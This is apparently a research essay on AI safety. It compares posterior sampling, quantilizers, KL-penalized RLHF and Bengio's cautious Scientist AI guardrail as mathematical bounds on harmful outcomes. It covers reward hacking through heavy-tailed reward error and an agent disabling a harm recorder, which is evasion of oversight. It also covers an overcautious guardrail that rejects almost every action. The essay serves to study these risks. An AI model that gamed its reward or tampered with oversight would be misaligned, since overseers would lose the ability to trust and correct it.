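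If $L_{\max}$ is infinite, $q^*$ is zero and the bound doesn't limit the cost. Posterior sampling can still behave well. For example, the mean and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the narrow curve might have uniform priors over some range. The hypotheses in which $\sigma$ is below a small number $\varepsilon$ and the mean is within $\varepsilon$ of one particular measurement then have prior probability proportional to $\varepsilon^2$ and posterior probability proportional to $\varepsilon$. A maximizer chooses a hypothesis from this region, but a sampler rarely does. The region's posterior probability still exceeds its prior probability by a factor proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, and since $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small, no finite factor works for every cost function.

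One fix is to forbid standard deviations below some floor. Another is to model the rounding that real instruments do. A rounded measurement has a probability instead of a density, and probabilities never exceed one, so $q^*$ is at least $Z$, which is positive. With discrete data the factor is therefore always finite, but it can still be absurdly large.

MacKay mentions a hypothesis called the "Sure Thing", which he credits to the physicist E. T. Jaynes. It says the data were certain to be exactly what they turned out to be, so its likelihood is 1. It belongs to a huge class of similar hypotheses, one for every possible data set, so each should get a minuscule prior. If we set aside a millionth of the prior for this class in the example of 100 coin tosses with half heads, and divide it equally among the $2^{100}$ members, $L_{\max}$ becomes 1 and the cost factor jumps from 8 to about $10^{31}$.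 Yet the posterior barely changes, because the Sure Thing that matches the data has a posterior probability of only about eight in a million.

This suggests a repair for costs that have a ceiling, such as the probability of a catastrophe. Set aside a group of hypotheses with a small total posterior probability $\delta$, and let $R$ be the largest density ratio among the rest. The harmful set $B$ splits into a part inside the group, with posterior probability at most $\delta$, and a part outside it, whose probability has grown by at most $R$. Hence

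$$P(B \mid D) \;\le\; \delta + R\,\pi(B).$$

For the coin, setting aside the one Sure Thing gives a $\delta$ of eight in a million and an $R$ of 8. For the Gaussian mixture, setting aside all hypotheses with $\sigma$ below $\varepsilon$ gives a $\delta$ proportional to $\varepsilon$ and an $R$ proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. Ignoring the constants, the best choice of $\varepsilon$ is $\sqrt{\pi(B)}$, and the bound becomes $2\sqrt{\pi(B)}$. If the prior chance of disaster is one in a trillion, the bound is about two in a million. The repair fails if the harm has no upper limit, because a hypothesis that was set aside could be harmful enough to outweigh any $\delta$.

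## How posterior sampling differs from a quantilizer

The greenhouse owner's posterior raises no hypothesis's probability by more than a factor of 10. A 0.1-quantilizer with her prior as its base and the likelihood as its score has the same limit. Posterior sampling draws the plug 54% of the time, the thermostat 36% and the timer 10%. But the quantilizer never draws the plug, and draws the thermostat 90% of the time and the timer 10%.

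A quantilizer multiplies the base probability of everything above its cutoff by the same factor, $1/q$. A posterior keeps every hypothesis that could have produced the data and gives the full factor only to the one that fits best. When the harm lies with the timer, the two rules have the same expected cost. If it lay with the thermostat instead, the quantilizer's expected cost would be 2.5 times the posterior's.

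A quantilizer also depends only on the order of the scores, whereas a posterior depends on their size. If the owner writes down each pair of failures twice and treats the records as independent, she squares every likelihood without changing the ranking. The quantilizer stays the same, but the posterior probability of the timer rises from 10% to 36%.

The designer of a quantilizer picks $q$ before seeing any scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes $q$ as a knob. Turning the knob seems to improve performance, but the risk grows until the system fails, possibly without warning. A cautious designer can leave $q$ alone, but the data determine $q^*$ for a posterior, and collecting more data usually lowers it.

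Posterior sampling and quantilization coincide when every likelihood is either zero or one fixed positive value, as when each theory makes deterministic predictions that the data either match or refute. Conditioning then removes the refuted theories and rescales the probabilities of the rest, as a quantilizer does when $q$ equals the total prior probability of the surviving theories.

### The two optimization problems

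A quantilizer maximizes the expected score under a cap of $1/q$ on every density ratio. A posterior also solves an optimization problem. It maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ln L(h)] - \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\pi), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_h P(h)\ln\frac{P(h)}{\pi(h)},$$

over all distributions $P$ on the hypotheses. The KL divergence is again the average log density ratio, this time under $P$.

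To see this, write $p^*$ for the posterior. Bayes' rule gives $\ln L(h) = \ln Z + \ln\frac{p^*(h)}{\pi(h)}$. Substituting this into the objective cancels the prior:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ln L] - \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\pi) = \ln Z - \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p^*).$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The maximum is therefore $\ln Z$, and only the posterior reaches it. $\square$

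| Rule for the heater | Expected log-likelihood | KL from prior | Difference | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw from the prior | −2.61 | 0 | −2.61 | 1 |
| Draw from the posterior | −1.85 | 0.45 | −2.30 | 10 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | −0.82 | 2.30 | −3.13 | 10 |
| Always the timer | 0 | 4.61 | −4.61 | 100 |

The quantilizer fits the data much better than the posterior does under the same cap on the density ratio, but it moves much further from the prior on average. The identity also implies that no rule with a KL divergence from the prior as small as the posterior's has a higher expected log-likelihood. So each rule is the best under some limit on its distance from the prior. The quantilizer's limit is on the largest density ratio, and the posterior's is on the average log ratio.

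The posterior's version of the problem turns up in the training of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model $r$ to people's preferences between texts. They then train a language model to earn a high reward, minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the original model $\pi_0$. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the optimum is

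$$P(x) = \frac{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z},$$

which is a posterior with the original model as the prior. For a literal likelihood, they assume that the reward is never positive and take $e^{r(x)}$ (at $\beta = 1$) as the probability that text $x$ meets the standard. If $r(x)$ is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, the optimum is the original model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. On this reading, training is variational inference, a standard technique that searches a restricted family of distributions for the one closest to the posterior.

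Korbak and colleagues use the Bayesian view to explain what the penalty is for. Without it, the optimal model produces only the highest-reward text, or the few texts tied for highest, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. The penalty prevents this "distribution collapse" by making the target a whole distribution. Preserving variety is a different goal from limiting rare harms, although they also acknowledge that models can exploit errors in the reward. They concede that the Bayesian view gives little guidance on settings such as $\beta$, which controls how far the posterior can move from the prior.

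### A KL budget is a weak limit on rare events

Suppose a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance under the prior. Another distribution raises this to 10% and leaves the relative probabilities of everything else unchanged. Its KL divergence from the prior is

$$0.1\,\ln\frac{0.1}{10^{-6}} + 0.9\,\ln\frac{0.9}{1-10^{-6}} \approx 1.15 - 0.09 = 1.06 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. A cap of the same nominal size would limit the log ratio to 1.06 for every item, which is a factor of $e^{1.06}$, or about 2.9. Under that cap, the disaster's probability could be at most 2.9 in a million. The KL budget let it grow by a factor of 100,000.

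The KL divergence is so small here because it takes the logarithm of the probability ratio and weights it by how often the event happens. Raising the probability of the same disaster from one in a million to one in a thousand adds only 0.006 nats.

Making the disaster rarer under the prior hardly tightens the budget:

| Chance under the prior | Highest chance with a KL of 1.06 nats | Highest chance with a ratio cap of 2.9 |
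|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 23% | 0.29% |
| One in a million | 10% | 2.9 in a million |
| One in a billion | 6.2% | 2.9 in a billion |
| One in a trillion | 4.5% | 2.9 in a trillion |

If a new prior makes disaster a million times less likely, a ratio cap lowers the limit on the probability of disaster by a factor of a million, but a KL budget lowers it only from 10% to 4.5%.

Ordinary data can produce a posterior like this. If the disastrous hypotheses correctly predict seventeen coin tosses that every other hypothesis treats as fair, their likelihood is $2^{17}$, or about 131,000, times higher, which raises their probability from one in a million to over 10%. A cap of $R$ on every ratio keeps the KL divergence below $\ln R$, but a small KL divergence doesn't imply that the largest ratio is small.

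### Costs with heavy tails

The table covers events that either happen or don't. If harm can be arbitrarily severe, a KL budget may not limit the expected harm at all.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if a quantity is heavy-tailed under a base distribution, some other distribution has an arbitrarily large average for it and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base. Heavy-tailed means that the chance of exceeding a value $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $t$. The proof raises the probability of exceeding a very high threshold $t$ from $p_t$ to $c/t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average, while the KL divergence is at most about $(c/t)\ln(1/p_t)$. For a heavy tail, $\ln(1/p_t)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence shrinks to zero as $t$ grows.

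Suppose the cost of a hypothesis drawn from the prior exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ for every $t$ above 1, so the average cost is 1.5. Raising the chance of a cost above one million from $10^{-18}$ to $10^{-4}$ increases the average by about 150, but the KL divergence from the prior is only 0.003 nats. If the ratio of new to prior probability were capped at 2.9, the average could not exceed 4.4. Bayesian updating can produce the same increase in probability if the hypotheses with costs above one million correctly predict 47 coin tosses to which the others assign even odds.

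Kwa and colleagues study rewards rather than costs. They write the reward as true value plus error, and show that when the error is heavy-tailed, a model can get an enormous reward while staying close to the original model and being no more useful than the original. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the optimal model's true value arbitrarily high.

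A log-likelihood used as the reward can't cause this problem. The likelihood $L(h)$ has mean $Z$ under the prior, so whenever $Z$ is finite, the prior probability that $L(h) \ge kZ$ is at most $1/k$, which gives the log-likelihood a light upper tail. The cost of a hypothesis need not have a light tail. For posterior sampling, the theorem therefore shows that a small KL divergence from the prior doesn't guarantee protection against heavy-tailed costs. It doesn't show that a typical posterior incurs them, because that depends on whether the costly hypotheses fit the data well.

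Quantilizers are also partly vulnerable to heavy-tailed error. Kwa and colleagues also consider a rule that draws from the base and keeps only options whose score exceeds a threshold, which is a quantilizer with $q$ equal to the share kept. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value falls back to the base's average as the threshold rises, because almost all the highest-scoring options are there because of their error. With $q$ held fixed, the expected overestimate is still at most $1/q$ times the base's, so the quantilizer's bound holds even when its selection adds almost no true value.

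The evidence on whether real rewards have heavy tails is mildly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 sequences from a chat model with the open reward model Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores looked roughly normal. A search for high-reward gibberish found only sequences with modest rewards and tiny probabilities. Using the best of these 1% of the time would take 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02. They note that the search covered only a small part of the space and that reward errors in practice are probably not independent of true value.

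### Between the average and the maximum

A limit on the average density ratio, without the logarithm, is stricter than a KL budget and looser than a ratio cap. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use this quantity to study how to pick a good response from a language model with an imperfect reward model. They call it coverage:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{P}\!\left[\frac{P(x)}{\gamma(x)}\right].$$

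If the reward model has a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$ under the base, then every selection method, no matter how much computation it uses, will in some cases fall short of a good policy with coverage at most $C$ by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$.

Coverage also limits costs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $\mathbb{E}_P[c] \le \sqrt{C\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c^2]}$, so this guarantee needs a base with a small average squared cost. If the average ratio is at most 2.9, a disaster with a one-in-a-million chance under the base has at most a 0.14% chance, and one with a one-in-a-trillion chance under the base has at most a 1.4-in-a-million chance. The limit falls with the square root of the base probability, so a better base helps, but less than it would with a ratio cap.

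Huang and colleagues build a selection rule by penalizing the average density ratio instead of the average log ratio. The resulting ratio is $\max\{0, (r(x)-\lambda)/\beta\}$, where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It grows linearly with the reward, whereas the ratio in a KL-penalized optimum grows exponentially. If rewards run from 0 to $20\beta$, the linear rule never exceeds a ratio of 21, while the exponential one can reach $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. The two rules don't select equally strongly at the same $\beta$, but the difference in shape matters more. A posterior has the exponential shape, with the log-likelihood as its reward.

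On school mathematics problems with a weak reward model, the linear rule raised a small model's accuracy by 0.9%, while taking the highest-scoring of 8,192 responses lowered it by 5.6%. With better reward models, the difference between the two methods was often not statistically significant.

### Is a quantilizer just a weak maximizer?

Picking one item out of a thousand takes about ten bits of information. According to one objection, a quantilizer is therefore only a maximizer with about $\log_2(1/q)$ bits of choice, and its randomness adds nothing.

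In a fixed pseudo-random list of strategies from the base distribution, one from the top fraction $q$ should appear within the first few multiples of $1/q$ entries, so its position takes about $\log_2(1/q)$ bits to write down. A maximizer that can choose any strategy with a description slightly longer than that will do at least as well as the worst strategy the quantilizer might pick. Conversely, if the base gives each $n$-bit strategy a probability of roughly $2^{-n}$, a quantilizer with $q$ slightly below $2^{-n}$ draws only strategies that score at least as well as the best $n$-bit one. On this view, someone who doubts that limiting a powerful system to a few dozen bits of output would make it safe should also doubt quantilizers.

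The objection is right about scores, but it doesn't account for the base distribution. Suppose people operating a robot by remote control succeed in making coffee half the time. A 0.25-quantilizer over their attempts always makes coffee, using two bits of selection. But it chooses from things people do with a coffee robot, while the maximizer chooses from all short programs. A disastrous plan with a 20-bit description has about a one-in-a-million chance under a base that weights plans by length. Under a base of human behaviour, its chance might be one in a trillion, so even a 20-bit quantilizer would choose it at most about once in a million times.

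A posterior has $\log_2(1/q^*)$ bits of choice, which is about 3.3 for the heater and 30 for ten coins with a hundred tosses each. The objection has more force here because the Scientist AI proposal uses a prior based on description length, the kind of base for which the argument works best. If a harmful theory is 40 bits long, its prior probability is about $2^{-40}$ whatever harm it might do, and data that provide 40 bits of selection can make it nearly certain. The reply about the base requires showing that harmful theories are much longer than the number of bits the data supply, which is hard to show for a posterior that has absorbed a large amount of data.

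### When sampling is as risky as taking the best

If the top hypothesis $\hat h$ has posterior probability $1-\varepsilon$, the sampler's expected cost is at least $(1-\varepsilon)\,c(\hat h)$. Sampling then avoids the harm of the top hypothesis with probability only $\varepsilon$. After twenty nights of the same failures, the greenhouse owner's posterior is concentrated almost entirely on the top hypothesis, and the expected cost is 99.9.

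This can happen quickly even from a very low prior. Suppose each observation favours one theory over its rivals by a tenth of a bit on average. Four hundred observations provide 40 bits, enough to cancel prior odds of a trillion to one against the theory. Another hundred make it a thousand times more probable than all its rivals together.

There are two situations in which sampling keeps some of its advantage:

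- Data never change the odds between two theories that fit equally well, which is the case Bengio and colleagues' argument relies on. The protection depends on the theories' relative prior probabilities, however. A harmful theory with a prior of one in a trillion still gets a quarter of the draws if its only surviving rival has a prior of three in a trillion.
- With continuous parameters, the posterior never narrows to a single point, so a sampler still usually misses a harm confined to the immediate neighbourhood of the best fit.

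A quantilizer with a fixed $q$ doesn't concentrate in this way. Its fixed cap protects by ignoring evidence that may be correct. At $q = 0.05$, it still draws the timer only 20% of the time after twenty nights, for an expected cost of 20. It draws the thermostat the other 80%, although the data have practically ruled it out.

One can also combine the two rules by maximizing expected log-likelihood minus KL divergence with a cap of $1/q$ on the density ratio. The solution is

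$$P(h) = \pi(h)\,\min\{\kappa L(h),\, 1/q\},$$

where $\kappa$ makes the probabilities add up to one. DiazDelaO and colleagues' rejection sampler produces a distribution of this form when its assumed maximum likelihood is too low. For the heater after two nights, a cap of 5 gives 57% to the plug, 38% to the thermostat and 5% to the timer, and halves the expected cost from 10 to 5. But as the data accumulate, the combined rule turns into a quantilizer with the same $q$. After twenty nights it draws the loose plug half the time, although the plug's posterior probability is about one in twenty billion.

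## What a correct prior and likelihood add to the bound

The factor $1/q^*$ holds for any bounded, non-negative score. But a likelihood is a probability, and the probabilities a hypothesis assigns to all possible data sets add up to one, so it can't fit all of them well. The timer hypothesis assigns probability 1 to failures at the same hour and therefore 0 to every other outcome, any of which would rule it out. If the model's probabilities are right, this limits the average cost of posterior sampling far more tightly than $1/q^*$ does.

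### A factor of 1 on average

Since the data now vary, write $p(D \mid h)$ for the likelihood and $Z(D)$ for the evidence. Suppose that:

- the true hypothesis is a random draw from the prior $\pi$;
- the data come from the true hypothesis with the probabilities $p(D \mid h)$;
- the cost $c(h)$ of each hypothesis is fixed before the data arrive.

The data set $D$ then occurs with probability $Z(D)$, so the posterior expected cost, averaged over possible data, is

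$$\sum_D Z(D) \sum_h \frac{\pi(h)\,p(D \mid h)}{Z(D)}\,c(h) \;=\; \sum_h \pi(h)\,c(h) \sum_D p(D \mid h) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[c].$$

The evidence cancels and the last sum over $D$ is one. Averaged over datasets, a posterior draw therefore has the same expected cost as a prior draw, however much data there is. This is because the sampled hypothesis has the same distribution as the true one given the data. Before the data arrive, the true hypothesis has distribution $\pi$, so the sampled one does too.

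In the greenhouse, the owner expects to see two failures at the same hour 10% of the time, and her expected cost in those cases is 10. The other 90% of the time, she can rule out the timer and her expected cost is 0. Her average is 1, the same as under the prior. A 0.05-quantilizer that scores by likelihood has an expected cost of 20 in the same 10% of cases, so its average is 2. Always following the best-fitting hypothesis gives an average of 10.

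An average of 1 leaves room for unlucky data, but not much. The posterior expected cost is never negative, so Markov's inequality gives

$$\Pr\!\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{post}}[c] \ge \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]}{\delta}\right) \le \delta.$$

If the cost reached that level more often, those cases alone would push the average above $\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]$. With $\delta = 0.1$, the owner's cost can reach 10 at most 10% of the time, and it does so exactly 10% of the time.

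For ten coins with a hundred tosses each, the factor $1/q^*$ could be a billion, so the bound gave no guarantee against a disaster with a prior probability of one in a billion. If the coins' biases come from the uniform prior, there is at least a 99.9% chance that this disaster's posterior probability is below one in a million. The two results are compatible because the factor of a billion applies to whichever tiny region the posterior concentrates on, and a disaster whose location is fixed in advance is unlikely to be there.

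Even if someone checks the posterior after every observation, the probability that the posterior cost ever reaches $\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. The averaging argument also applies to each new observation, with the current posterior as the prior, so the posterior cost is a martingale, a process whose expected next value always equals its current value. The bound then follows from Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality to an entire non-negative martingale. For the heater, the cost ever reaches 99 with probability at most 1/99. The timer is the cause 1% of the time, and the cost then does eventually pass 99, so the bound is nearly exact. It applies to the expected cost of one draw at any moment and doesn't limit the total cost of many draws.

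### When one hypothesis is true

The owner has one heater, and its fault is not a random draw from anything. Suppose instead that a particular hypothesis $h^*$ is true and has positive prior probability. The evidence is a sum that includes the term $\pi(h^*)\,p(D \mid h^*)$, so

$$p(D \mid h^*) \le \frac{Z(D)}{\pi(h^*)}.$$

Averaging the posterior cost over data from $h^*$ then gives

$$\sum_D p(D \mid h^*)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{post}}[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{\pi(h^*)} \sum_D Z(D)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{post}}[c] \;=\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]}{\pi(h^*)}.$$

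The bound requires the true hypothesis to be on the list, the likelihood to be correct for that hypothesis, and the cost to be fixed before the data arrive. It doesn't require the prior to describe how often each hypothesis is true, and it doesn't depend on the amount of data.

| True cause | Prior | Average cost after two nights | Average cost in the long run | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose plug | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.1 |
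| Cold thermostat | 0.09 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| Forgotten timer | 0.01 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

Weighting either column of average costs by the prior gives 1, so the factor of 1 hides large differences between worlds.

The bound resembles the earlier ceiling of $1/\pi(\hat h)$, but it uses the prior of the true hypothesis instead of the prior of $\hat h$, the best-fitting hypothesis, which may fit only by chance. Jaynes's Sure Thing hypothesis, which assigns probability 1 to the observed data, could push $1/q^*$ to $10^{31}$. Even then, if the true hypothesis has a prior of 1%, the average cost is at most 100 times the prior cost.

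If $c$ is 1 on a harmful set $B$ and 0 elsewhere, the average probability of drawing a harmful hypothesis is at most $\pi(B)/\pi(h^*)$. For this bound to be small, harmful hypotheses must together be much less likely under the prior than the true one. When harms differ in size, the comparison must weight each hypothesis by its cost. Suppose the prior halves with each bit of a hypothesis's length, and the harmful hypotheses have a combined prior of $2^{-60}$. If the true hypothesis is 40 bits long, the sampler draws a harmful one at most about once in a million times on average, but if it is 80 bits long, the bound is about a million, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

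The data can bring the sampler close to this limit. Suppose they rule out every theory except the truth $h^*$ and a set $B$ of harmful theories that have made the same predictions as the truth so far. The posterior probability of $B$ is then $\pi(B)/(\pi(B)+\pi(h^*))$, which is nearly $\pi(B)/\pi(h^*)$ when $\pi(B)$ is much smaller than $\pi(h^*)$.

### The general form

Let $p^*(D)$ be the real distribution of the data, whatever produces it, and suppose that $p^*(D) \le K\,Z(D)$ for every $D$. Since costs are non-negative, averaging over the real data costs at most $K$ times as much as averaging over the predicted data:

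$$\sum_D p^*(D)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{post}}[c] \;\le\; K\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[c].$$

This is the quantilizer's cap applied to data sets instead of options. If the prior and likelihood are correct, $K = 1$. If a single listed hypothesis $h^*$ is true, $K$ is at most $1/\pi(h^*)$. The bound from Markov's inequality still holds with $K/\delta$ in place of $1/\delta$, and so does the bound from Ville's inequality if the same $K$ works for data of every length.

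The general form also covers a prior that is wrong about how often each hypothesis is true. Suppose a forgotten timer explains one in five such failures, and the other two causes keep their relative frequencies. The ratio of real frequency to the owner's prior is largest for the timer, at $0.20/0.01$, so $K$ is at most 20. Her average cost is about 2.7 after two nights and rises towards 20 with more nights.

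When a parameter is continuous, each exact value has prior probability zero, so $1/\pi(h^*)$ is infinite. If the true value is drawn from the prior restricted to a region $A$, the same argument gives $K \le 1/\pi(A)$. For example, if the prior on a coin's chance of heads is uniform and the true chance is drawn from between 0.49 and 0.51, this bound is 50 for any number of tosses. If the coin is exactly fair, the smallest valid $K$ is about $0.8\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ tosses, the same as the earlier factor for balanced data. When no hypothesis describes the world, $K$ can still be finite for a given amount of data, but it may grow quickly as data accumulate.

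### Costs that depend on the data or the truth

The assumption that costs are fixed in advance is easy to overlook. For example, a prior over a hundred tosses of a fair coin might give a 50% chance to the coin being fair and divide the rest equally among the $2^{100}$ Sure Things. Whatever sequence comes up, the matching Sure Thing then has a posterior probability of exactly one half, because its prior is $2^{100}$ times smaller than the fair coin's and its likelihood is $2^{100}$ times larger.

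If the harm belongs to one Sure Thing chosen beforehand, the data will almost never match it, and its average posterior probability equals its prior, $2^{-101}$. But if an adversary sees the data before choosing which hypothesis is harmful, the adversary can pick the matching Sure Thing, which the sampler draws half the time. This raises the expected cost by a factor of $2^{100}$, although the truth has a prior of one half and the fixed-truth bound would have allowed only a factor of 2. The bound with $1/q^*$ still holds because it covers every data set and every cost function separately, and here it holds with equality. A large $1/q^*$ is therefore dangerous if somebody can see the data and influence which hypotheses do harm.

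Harm may also depend on which hypothesis is true. Suppose a thief samples from a thousand equally likely combinations for a safe, and the harm is that the safe opens. A draw from the prior succeeds one time in a thousand. If the data reveal the combination, a posterior draw always succeeds. The factor is 1,000 rather than 1 because the harm from drawing a combination depends on whether it is the right one. For a fixed true combination, harm depends only on the draw, so the bound of $1/\pi(h^*)$ applies, and this example meets it exactly.

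The factor of 1 is an identity that holds for any prior and likelihood if the average uses the probabilities that the model itself predicts, so it is not evidence that the model is correct. An owner who is certain that a poltergeist unplugs her heater can do the same calculation and expect the same factor. The safety theorem for the Scientist AI's Predictor has a related limitation. Bengio and colleagues measure the Predictor's danger with the posterior $P_n$, not the true distribution $P^*$, and leave open whether the data contain enough information for $P_n$ to identify the relevant hazards.

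### How far the truth can fall

A sampler can go wrong by losing the truth as well as by favouring harmful hypotheses. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, study the ratio of the prior to the posterior at the true hypothesis. When the data come from $h^*$ and every possible data set has positive probability under it, the average of this ratio is

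$$\sum_D p(D \mid h^*)\,\frac{\pi(h^*)}{P(h^* \mid D)} \;=\; \sum_D p(D \mid h^*)\,\frac{Z(D)}{p(D \mid h^*)} \;=\; 1.$$

The ratio of the truth's prior probability to its posterior probability is a martingale that starts at 1. By Ville's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior probability of the truth never falls below $\delta\,\pi(h^*)$.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas use this to build ranges of plausible values that, with a chosen probability, contain the truth at every moment. In one example, they drew balls without replacement from an urn with 650 green balls and 350 red ones. After 61 draws, they could conclude with 95% confidence that most of the balls were green, and they could have stopped whenever they liked. The method is valid for any prior that gives some probability to every value, and a bad prior only makes the ranges wider. The cost bound is more sensitive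 to a bad prior because $\pi(h^*)$ appears in its denominator.

### Thompson sampling with a poor prior

Posterior sampling has long been used to make decisions. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards. Thompson sampling draws a model from the posterior, takes the best action under that model, and updates on the reward. The usual measure of loss is regret, the total expected reward given up by not always taking the best action.

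Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, study how regret depends on $p$, the prior probability of the true model. The regret averaged over the prior is a sum that includes $p$ times the regret under the true model. The other terms are nonnegative, so the regret under the true model is at most the average divided by $p$. This is the same argument as the one behind $1/\pi(h^*)$, applied to a loss that depends on which model is true.

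For two actions and two models, Liu and Li find a milder dependence on the prior. After $T$ steps the regret is at most of order $\sqrt{T/p}$, provided no single reward can shift the odds between the models by more than a constant factor. A prior of $p = 1\%$ on the true model therefore raises the bound about tenfold compared with a prior near one, rather than a hundredfold. Their proof uses the fact that the inverse of the true model's posterior probability is a martingale, even though the agent's choices determine which data it sees.

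Liu and Li also construct a case that shows the dependence on $p$ is real. One action pays off half the time under both models. The other pays off slightly more often under the true model and slightly less often under the false one. An agent that mostly believes the false model keeps taking the first action, which reveals nothing about which model is right. It tries the second action only when it draws the true model, about once in every $1/p$ steps at first. Liu and Li suggest that Thompson sampling may explore too little in general.

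*Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent whose prior differs from the one its environments are drawn from. If the largest difference between the two priors' probabilities for any event is $\varepsilon$ and average rewards lie between 0 and 1, using the wrong prior reduces total reward over $H$ steps by at most $2H^2\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this bound is 0.5 over five steps but 200 over a hundred, which is more than the total reward available. The paper also proves that the $H^2$ growth is unavoidable in the worst case, up to a constant.

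A small $\varepsilon$ is a reasonable goal for ordinary rewards but a poor one for rare disasters. Two priors can differ by only 0.01 while one gives a disaster a 1% chance and the other gives it one in a billion. Their density ratio, which sets $K$, is then ten million. Simchowitz and colleagues also question the common claim that any small amount of prior probability on the truth is enough. It may be enough over a very long horizon, but a news site has only a few chances to recommend articles before a new visitor leaves.

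All these results assume that the likelihoods are right. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) says that the behaviour and performance of Thompson sampling are still poorly understood when this assumption is dropped.

### Trusting the most worried plausible theory

An AI could consider every plausible hypothesis instead of sampling one that might be harmful. Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* proposes that an AI reject any action for which some plausible hypothesis predicts major harm. If the correct hypothesis is among the plausible ones and predicts major harm, the AI will refuse.

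*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) turns this into theorems. They imagine a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. The others could outvote her, but the highest estimate of harm on the committee is at least as high as hers. The theorems assume a countable set of theories that includes the true one with positive prior probability, an exact posterior, and a yes-or-no harm event to which each theory assigns a probability.

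The simpler result also assumes that observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that no two theories are identical. The posterior then converges to the true theory with probability one, so from some point on the true theory has the highest posterior probability. After that point, the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm must predict at least as much harm as the true theory, because its product is at least as large and its posterior probability is no higher. The theorem is hard to rely on because it does not specify when that point comes.

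For data that are not independent, Bengio and colleagues use the guarantee that the truth keeps at least $\delta\,\pi(h^*)$ of the posterior. One consequence is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true chance of harm never exceeds

$$\max_h \frac{P(h \mid D)\,P(\text{harm} \mid h, D)}{\delta\,\pi(h^*)}.$$

They note that this can be far above 1. For a stronger result, they rank theories by posterior probability and keep each one whose probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all theories ranked above it. If $\alpha < \delta\,\pi(h^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory $h^*$ is in this set at all times. The highest probability of harm predicted by any theory in the set is then an upper bound on the true probability of harm.

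This avoids the demanding condition in the sampling bound. Harmful theories may now have more prior probability than the truth, because a false theory that implies an action is safe can't override a true theory that implies it is dangerous. The designer only needs a lower limit on $\pi(h^*)$. But if the truth has a prior of one in a thousand and $\delta$ is 1%, $\alpha$ must be below one in a hundred thousand. For a 40-bit truth under the length-based prior, $\alpha$ must be below about $10^{-14}$, and almost any action will be dangerous according to some theory that improbable.

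Bengio and colleagues saw this in a simulation. An agent chose among ten actions whose rewards depended on a hidden string of ten binary digits, and any reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the episode. When $\alpha$ was near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare and the agent earned little. When $\alpha$ was near one, the guardrail rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values performed much like averaging the predicted harm over the posterior. At large $\alpha$, the guardrail's estimate of harm was usually too low for actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

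The extra caution is more valuable when data can't distinguish between theories. For example, the harm variable might mean that harm occurred under one theory, and that somebody recorded harm under another. The two theories make the same predictions as long as the recording works, so a sampler keeps drawing the second at its original odds against the first. Whenever it draws the second, it doesn't treat disabling the recorder as harmful. If $\alpha$ is small enough, the cautious set very probably contains both theories. The guardrail can then block even the first attempt to disable the recorder, provided that tampering is harmful under the first theory.

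This protection disappears if the computed posterior leaves out the true theory. In his earlier proposal, Bengio considers this the most serious kind of error, because a neural network that gives a theory almost no probability will almost never sample it, so the mistake will probably go undetected. Wrongly including an alarming theory only makes the system more cautious. He hopes to make omissions less likely by having the system consider every theory in the scientific literature. Under a prior that favors short descriptions, these theories would also start out fairly probable, since a citation is a short description.

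*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned forum draft, objects that checking whether the set contains an adequate theory of the world is as hard as the original safety problem. The objection seems mostly right for a system with open-ended uses, and it applies equally to the sampling bound's $\pi(h^*)$. A designer could perhaps argue that the true theory takes at most a certain number of bits to describe, which would give a lower limit on its prior probability without identifying the theory. For the sampling bound, she would still have to show that harmful theories have far less prior probability than that limit.

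## What it means to trust a prior over hypotheses

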